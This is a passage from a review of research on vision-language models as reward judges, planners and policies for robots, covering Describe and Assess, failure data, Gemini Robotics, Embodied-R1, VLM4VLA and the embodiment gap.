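This comparison uses the smaller RoboReward model. The larger 8B version has a published error of 0.665, slightly lower than that of Describe and Assess with Gemini 3 Flash. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, asked a single direct question, matched the 0.63 error that Describe and Assess reached with GPT-6 Astra. A strong model at a high reasoning setting may not need the separate steps.

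Results on Robometer's test recordings suggest the same. With one direct question, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.278 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.515. Describe and Assess raised these scores to 0.407 and 0.620. The newer model scored higher with the direct question than the older one did with Describe and Assess. With Gemini 4 Argon, the method made no difference. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Google had trained that model on the recordings, but it may instead have become good enough to judge them directly.

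### Why separation alone made things worse

If confirmation bias were the main problem, hiding the instruction from the description step should have been enough. The researchers tested each part of the method with Gemini 3.7 Flash, again on Robometer's recordings.

| Description made without the instruction | Objects listed first | Finished state defined | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.486 |
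| No | No | Yes | 0.561 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.343 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.457 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.546 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.626 |

Hiding the instruction lowered the score from 0.486 to 0.343. A model that doesn't know the task may leave out the object that matters, or describe it too vaguely for the assessor to identify. Listing the objects first fixed this. Defining the finished state helped even when the model could see the instruction throughout, which suggests that part of the problem was a vague idea of what counts as success.

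The paper's text overstates these gains. It reports an improvement of 0.18 from defining the finished state and 0.26 from the full method, but the figures in the table give 0.075 and 0.14. The larger gains would fit a starting score of about 0.37, so they may come from an earlier version of the experiment. In the table, hiding the instruction and listing the objects together add 0.065 to the score of a judge that already defines the finished state. This is consistent with the instruction causing some bias, but doesn't show that it is the main cause.

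Another of their results counts against blaming the instruction alone. When they paired videos with instructions for other tasks, the judges trained on robot data mostly detected the mismatch, even though these judges see the instruction and the video together. RoboReward had been trained on thousands of such mismatches. Seeing the instruction does much less harm to a model that has learned that the instruction may not match the video.

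### What a description leaves out

Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can be only as precise as the description it is based on. Exact distances and spatial relations are hard to put into words, and the assessor can't use anything the description omits. In one example, a robot that had to measure out 16 grams of coffee beans stopped at 14.8. The method scored this at 92%, which is about right, but a digital scale displayed the weight. Nothing displays how far a lid has turned, and "the lid is on the jar" could describe either a closed jar or one with the lid just resting on top.

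Descriptions can also be wrong. In a failed attempt to turn on a lamp, the model wrote that the gripper was touching the switch and "attempting to manipulate it", although its prompt had told it not to guess at the robot's purpose. It also gave the gripper's distance from a power strip as about five centimetres, which is hard to estimate from an ordinary video.

The method is also slow, taking 24 to 58 seconds to score one recording with the Gemini models tested. It is therefore better suited to scoring finished attempts than to rewarding a robot as it moves.

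One advantage of a written judgment over a number is that it can explain what went wrong. A language model wrote programs to control a simulated robot arm and could retry after failing. It succeeded 40.6% of the time when it could see its earlier programs and whether they had worked, and 51.4% when it also received an explanation of each failure.

### The case for keeping the failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that good judges need far more recordings of robots behaving badly. They tested how often three judges preferred the same attempt as a human evaluator in pairs of RoboArena attempts. The judges matched the human choice on 72 to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on 52 to 62% for using tools, where guessing would match 50%.

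These figures show that the judges were unreliable. The evidence that they were also too generous comes from individual videos. In one, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three judges' scores kept rising. In another, nuts spilled outside a plate while two of the judges reported steady progress. The researchers also ranked attempts by adding up the rewards from every frame, so a slow attempt could outscore a quick one if its recording had more frames.

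Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to the prompt for GVL, which used GPT-5 as its model. Written descriptions of common failures hardly helped. Adding videos of those failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, GVL improved by about 10% only when the examples also included the correct reward for each moment of the failure. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains might be smaller on a task for which no failures have been observed.

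A judge can't learn caution from successes alone, because one that gives every attempt full marks makes no mistakes on a collection of perfect demonstrations. Such a collection contains no failures, so it can't show what share of them the judge would accept. For the same reason, Tian and colleagues doubt that better estimates of a judge's uncertainty can replace failure data.

Another objection is that the models judging these attempts lack senses rather than data, since a camera can't feel whether a grasp is firm. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the attempts without touch or force sensors. That is a fair answer when the failure is a spilled nut, but the evaluators had probably run the trials themselves and may have seen more than the cameras recorded.

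The manufactured failures in RoboReward are a cheaper alternative, and they clearly help. But a robot putting a pepper in a pot still moves competently when its video is paired with a new instruction, and a shortened video shows an unfinished task rather than a botched one. Neither kind of video shows a grasp slipping or a lid knocking into a bowl. Tian and colleagues want simulators and video models to generate more physical failures like these, with real failures to keep them accurate. Their most practical request is for laboratories and companies to stop throwing away the failures their robots already produce every day.

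## Does training on images, video and robot data close the gap?

These models have mostly gone without evidence from failed attempts, and images, video and robot data could supply other evidence they lack. In the example of the one-armed robot and its jar of jam, a model can learn from captioned photographs to recognize a jar, see that the lid is on and notice that the gripper is already holding a sponge. Video also shows what follows an action, for example that a jar turns along with its lid when nobody holds the glass. But most videos show people, who can hold the jar with their other hand. Only recordings from the robot itself show what it achieved with its own fingers and motors.

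Some facts don't appear in pictures. A full carton of milk can look the same as an empty one. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that current models also lack signals from inside a body, such as those for hunger, temperature and movement, and that tests of embodiment have ignored this. A robot gripper doesn't need to sense hunger, but the positions of a robot's joints and the force on its fingers are internal signals too, and a model that judges from a camera alone doesn't get them.

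### From PaLM-E to Gemini Robotics

PaLM, the language model in SayCan, received no images. In 2023, Google built PaLM-E, which took images and words together as input and wrote plans as text for separate policies to carry out. RT-2, from the same year, produced the movements itself. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google made RT-2 by training PaLM-E and another vision-language model, PaLI-X, on a mixture of robot recordings and ordinary image-and-text data. Google divided each range of movement into small steps and gave each step a token, so the model could predict gripper movements the same way it predicted words.

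Knowledge from the web carried over to robot control only in part, less than had been hoped. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models Cannot Be Verified to Perform Physical Reasoning*, point to cases in the appendix of the RT-2 paper in which the robot went to the right object but couldn't cope with a pen that rolled or a banana whose weight shifted. RT-2's developers attributed these failures to the robot recordings, which limited the movements the model could learn.

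Google's current family, Gemini Robotics, uses separate models for planning and movement. The ER ("embodied reasoning") models are vision-language models that find objects, point, plan and judge progress. The others are vision-language-action models that move the robot. At the launch in March 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the ER model succeeded two to three times as often as Gemini 2.0 when handling everything from perception to writing control code. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a single action model for three quite different robots. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that ER 1.6 beat both ER 1.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on tests that included reading instruments and detecting success. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced the latest action model on 10 November, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety.

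ER 2, released in July, has the most informative published scores. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report 57.4% accuracy on a test in which the model sorts each frame of a video into one of five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Guessing would score 20% if the bands were equally common. The score doesn't show how large the mistakes are, because putting a frame at 39% in the 40–60% band counts as wrong, just as putting it in the 80–100% band does.

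In a second test, the model must identify the exact frame in which something happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 scored 91.3%, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. That error is small enough for deciding that a bag is tied, but rather large for stopping a pour when the cup is nearly full.

Hansen and Xu also had ER 2 direct a real robot's policy, a simulated robot's policy, and a person steering a robot by remote control. ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 with all three. The remote-control test is useful because a person makes fewer motor errors, so a larger share of the remaining failures must come from the planner.

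NVIDIA's Cosmos models take a similar approach. In January 2026, NVIDIA released Cosmos Reason 2, a vision-language model with 2 or 8 billion parameters. It led the Physical AI Bench leaderboard at the time. Its successor, Cosmos 3, joins a reasoning part to a generating part. According to NVIDIA, the generating part produces video and robot actions based on the reasoning part's analysis. A model like this could in principle show the result of an action before the robot tries it, but it would have to predict failures correctly. The world model in VLAW often didn't do that until its developers added the robot's own attempts to its training data.

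### Acting better and judging better

Most of these scores measure how well a model sees or acts, so they may not be good evidence of how well it judges whether an action is feasible.

Suppose a robot can open 40 of 100 jars, and a model that is asked about each jar beforehand always answers "yes". The model is right 40% of the time. Engineers then improve the robot's grip until it opens 80 of the jars. The model still answers "yes" every time and is now right 80% of the time, though its judgment hasn't changed at all. A fairer measure is

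P(yes | robot succeeds) − P(yes | robot fails)

which is 1 − 1 = 0 both before and after. A model that approved 90% of the jars the robot went on to open and 20% of the others would score 0.7. This is the same quantity, J, that determines how well a robot can learn from a checker that makes mistakes.

Google has begun to test this kind of judgment with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). It measures, among other things, whether the planner can predict if a task is possible and ask for help when it is unsure. The announcements of the July models report progress on obeying safety constraints and noticing people nearby, but they give no score for predicting whether a task is possible.

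An earlier test in the series, ASIMOV-2.0, covered limits specific to a robot's body, such as its force and reach. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke these limits at least 30% of the time when it had to combine them with physics and images. Those models date from 2025, but newer models trained for robotics are not necessarily cautious. ER 1.6 abstained less than half as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on the instructions in RoboAbstention.

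The best evidence that judging itself has improved comes from general models scoring finished attempts. On Robometer's recordings, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked attempts nearly twice as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro when both were asked the same direct question. But the models were judging what had already happened, and a model can recognize a loose lid in a video without being able to predict that a certain gripper will leave it loose.

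### Pointing at the right place

*Embodied-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training that improved what a robot achieved. The small vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 3B was taught to mark places in an image: an object, a free spot to put something, the part of a tool to hold, or a series of points along which an object should travel. Other software turns these marks into movements, using depth readings and, in one version, a motion planner that avoids collisions.

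They trained the model by reinforcement learning because such questions often have many right answers. If the instruction is to mark an empty spot on a table, an example with one marked spot teaches the model to prefer that spot, while a reward can accept all of them. For placement, the reward was

R = 0.7 × (point is in the right region) + 0.2 × (closeness to its centre) + 0.1 × (correct format)

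The trained model was 56.6% accurate on a test of where to grasp kitchen, workshop and garden tools, compared with 23.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 40.2% for a version that learned from fixed examples. The score for finding a suitable free spot rose from 31.1% to 69.5%.

The gains carried over to a real arm. In eight tabletop tasks with five or six attempts each, Embodied-R1 averaged 87.5% without any training on those tasks, while the best earlier pointing model averaged 25.0%. Its lead in simulation was much less certain. It averaged 56.2% over four tasks, against 53.8% for a system called SoFar, and with 24 runs of each task that is a difference of about two runs. (The paper also gives the vision-language-action model π0-FAST an average of 48.3%, but its four task scores average only 32.1%.)

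So a vision-language model can learn a good deal about affordances from images and rewards, but only about where to act. A mark on a pan's handle is the same for a wide gripper and a narrow one, so Yuan and colleagues can reuse the marks on different robots, but the marks can't rule out a grasp. The robot grasped a moka pot in only two of six attempts. For tasks that depend on contact, the researchers added the missing knowledge separately. Wiping a blackboard required a controller that kept the pressure constant, and pressing a bottle required a force-sensing policy trained on 50 demonstrations.

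### Reaching the object and failing to finish

Other researchers have measured how far a robot gets when one model handles both seeing and moving. Fang and colleagues tested six policies on 50 simulated tasks, most of which involved putting one object on another. Some tasks had unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions or extra objects on the table. For each attempt, they recorded three things:

- intention: the gripper came within a small distance of the correct object at any moment
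- grasp: the gripper took hold of it at any moment
- success: the robot completed the task

The table shows the averages. Octo, listed at the bottom for comparison, is an older kind of policy that isn't built on a pretrained vision-language model.

| Policy | Intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, trained on one robot dataset | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π0, pretrained on other robot data first | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
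| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Octo Small | 31.5% | 13.9% | 1.6% |

The best policy lost about a quarter of its attempts at each stage after reaching the object:

0.895 × 0.745 × 0.733 ≈ 0.489

Magma lost about half at each stage. The policies generally grasped a coke can, which wasn't in the training set, more often than a carrot, which was, so unfamiliar objects weren't the main reason. Changing only where the object had to go could also alter the grasp success rate by up to 40%, though the grasp itself should have been the same.

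Fang and colleagues conclude that the vision-language model gives a policy good intentions that it can't carry out. The results on simple tasks support this. Octo Base had the correct intention on 74.7% of the original tasks but completed 8.3% of them. However, the measure can overstate intention, because the original scenes contain just two objects and a gripper can pass near the right one by accident.

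Intentions were also less reliable than the paper's text suggests. It puts them at 80 to 100% in every category for most of the policies with a vision-language model, but those policies reached the right object in only 39 to 56% of attempts when the instruction described it indirectly and the table also held a distracting object. When the task was to move a carton of orange juice with an orange beside it, all the policies often went for the wrong object. As with the brake and the parking ticket, an association between words seems to have outweighed the facts of the scene.

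Some of this understanding seems to have been lost in robot training. Before that training, PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, answered simple questions about such instructions well. SpatialVLA, which had been through robot training, went from 100% correct intentions to 52.1% when instructions used less common verbs. Training on reworded instructions removed this problem for one version of π0, whose correct intentions stayed at 98.6%, but its success rate still fell from 56.6% to 45.1%.

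### Do a model's test scores predict control?

If judging and acting drew on the same knowledge, a vision-language model with better scores should make a better robot policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* with 24 vision-language models, some of which had extra training on embodied tasks. They added the same small action module to each model, increasing its parameters by less than 1%, and trained all the models on the same robot data in three simulators.

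Starting from a pretrained model consistently worked better than training from scratch, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it learned control. Kosmos-2, from 2023, did better than the much newer Qwen2.5-VL in some of the environments. The researchers also gave Qwen2.5-VL extra training in seven embodied skills, such as pointing, estimating depth and answering questions about a robot's surroundings. Higher scores on those skills did not reliably lead to better control.

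This seems to conflict with Embodied-R1, which improved a robot by teaching a model to point. The results probably differ because Embodied-R1 passes its points directly to the software that moves the arm, so better points mean better movements, while the model in VLM4VLA learns a new output and nothing makes it use its ability to point.

The set-up may also hide some advantages of stronger models. Each policy received a single image of 224 by 224 pixels and no information about the robot's joint positions. One of the three simulators provided only 96 runs per model, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and noise of that size weakens any correlation. Simulation is also a poor test of knowledge about friction and weight. Still, an engineer shouldn't choose a robot's policy by the question-answering scores of the model inside it.

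Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that vision limited control more than language did. Control got worse when they froze the part of the model that processes images, and improved when they trained that part on information about actions. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) offers a possible reason. Information useful for movement was often strongest well before the last stage of visual processing, but most policies use the last stage. That stage may discard details that a caption doesn't need, such as the exact angle of a handle, and a larger model alone didn't recover them.

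These experiments show that better answers don't ensure better actions, but none of them tests whether a policy that has learned to act can also predict what it will fail at.

### Can anyone verify physical reasoning?

Chen, Manchester and Chen argued in June 2026 that the usual tests can't show whether any of this training produces physical reasoning. They separate what a model knows about the meaning of a scene, such as which object is the cup and where it should go (z_sem), from physical facts such as mass, friction and the shape of the contact (z_phys). To credit good performance to knowledge from the web, one has to assume that the choice of action a hardly depends on the physical facts once the meaning is known:

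π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

A full cup and an empty one that look alike violate this assumption if they need different grips.

In their view, a success rate can't test the assumption because a robot may succeed by understanding the instruction, by handling the object well or by having practised in nearly the same scene. The source of the ability is also unclear, since an object that is new to the robot data may appear often in the web images. Most benchmarks contain only feasible tasks, so they wouldn't show whether robot training had erased a model's ability to recognize infeasible ones.

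*LangForce* (2026) shows that a policy can succeed at a task without understanding instructions. It trained a policy on simulated household tasks without ever showing it an instruction. The policy succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions. The scene alone was usually enough to identify the task.

The complaint about impossible tasks is a little out of date, because ConflictVLA-Bench and *OGAM* (October 2026) both include them. *OGAM* generated 87 instructions and classed 24 as feasible. Four policies completed none of those 24. One of them, OpenVLA, instead performed or visibly attempted a task from its training in 43 of the 87 episodes. Because the policies failed the feasible tasks too, their failure on the infeasible ones is weak evidence about whether they can recognize an impossible task.

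Chen, Manchester and Chen overstate parts of their argument. They hold that a model trained on still images and text can't represent physical properties at any scale, but a caption can mention that a bowling ball is heavy, and a wet bar of soap looks slippery. Such training can't show how two objects that look and sound the same differ. A vision-language-action model also learns from robot recordings, which show the consequences of movements. The paper cites SayCan as evidence that pretrained models could already score what a robot can do, although those scores came from a value function and hand-written rules.

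The title also claims more than the argument supports, because the paper proposes a workable test. A researcher would ask a robot for "the heavier cup" when two cups look the same, and record separately whether it chooses the right one and whether it lifts that cup properly. For the test to be fair, the robot would need to be allowed to try both cups, as a person would. The researcher would then keep the instruction fixed and change the weight or the surface to see whether the robot's movements adapt.

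Testing whether a model can judge feasibility requires a further measurement, taken before the robot moves. *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers* (2026) describes a format that allows this. One agent chooses the actions and decides whether the task is feasible, with a separate label for each of three kinds of infeasibility. The agent works in a flat workspace seen from above, which is far simpler than a kitchen.

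### Moving to another body

Robot recordings provide the most direct evidence of feasibility, but each one is about a particular robot. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) reviewed what still has to be done when a shared model or dataset moves to a new robot body. They call this the embodiment gap. For the same goal, "lift the cup", a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp. Even the same command to move the gripper by a few centimetres can have different physical results on two robots.

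They placed 21 groups of methods on a map with two axes. The first shows what the robots share, from plans and meanings to details of the body. The second shows what kind of work mostly remains on the new robot: connecting a plan to its skills, matching commands to its controls, managing contact and force, or stopping safely and recovering. Shared plans transfer easily but leave nearly all the physical work undone, while shared movements get closer to execution but depend more on the body they came from. Placing methods on the second axis took some judgment. Three researchers sorted them independently, and all three agreed on only 10 of the 21 groups.

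This pattern fits the results for images and text. Knowing that jars have lids is useful to every robot, but it isn't enough to determine what a particular gripper can do. Data from other robots can even reduce performance. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the version of π0 first trained on data from other robots completed fewer tasks than the version trained only on recordings from the robot being tested. The final training may have suited one version better than the other, so this result is only a reason for caution about mixed data.

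Adapting a model to a new robot has become much easier, at least for robots with two arms. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can learn to control a new one in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even if its shape and sensors are very different. Success still varies widely across hands and tasks. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post about Google DeepMind's published charts, gives a success rate of 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. Because the tasks differ too, these figures don't isolate the effect of the hand, but they do show that knowing which model a robot uses isn't enough to predict what it can do.

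Two hundred examples may be enough to teach a policy how a new arm moves, but ordinary demonstrations contain little about which lids are too wide or which grasps slip. Similarly, none of the 21 groups in the map by Domae and colleagues fell into the row for safe stopping and recovery, which the reviewers attribute to a lack of research on the problem. Robots are most likely to need safe stopping and recovery when their policy has just been transferred to a new body.
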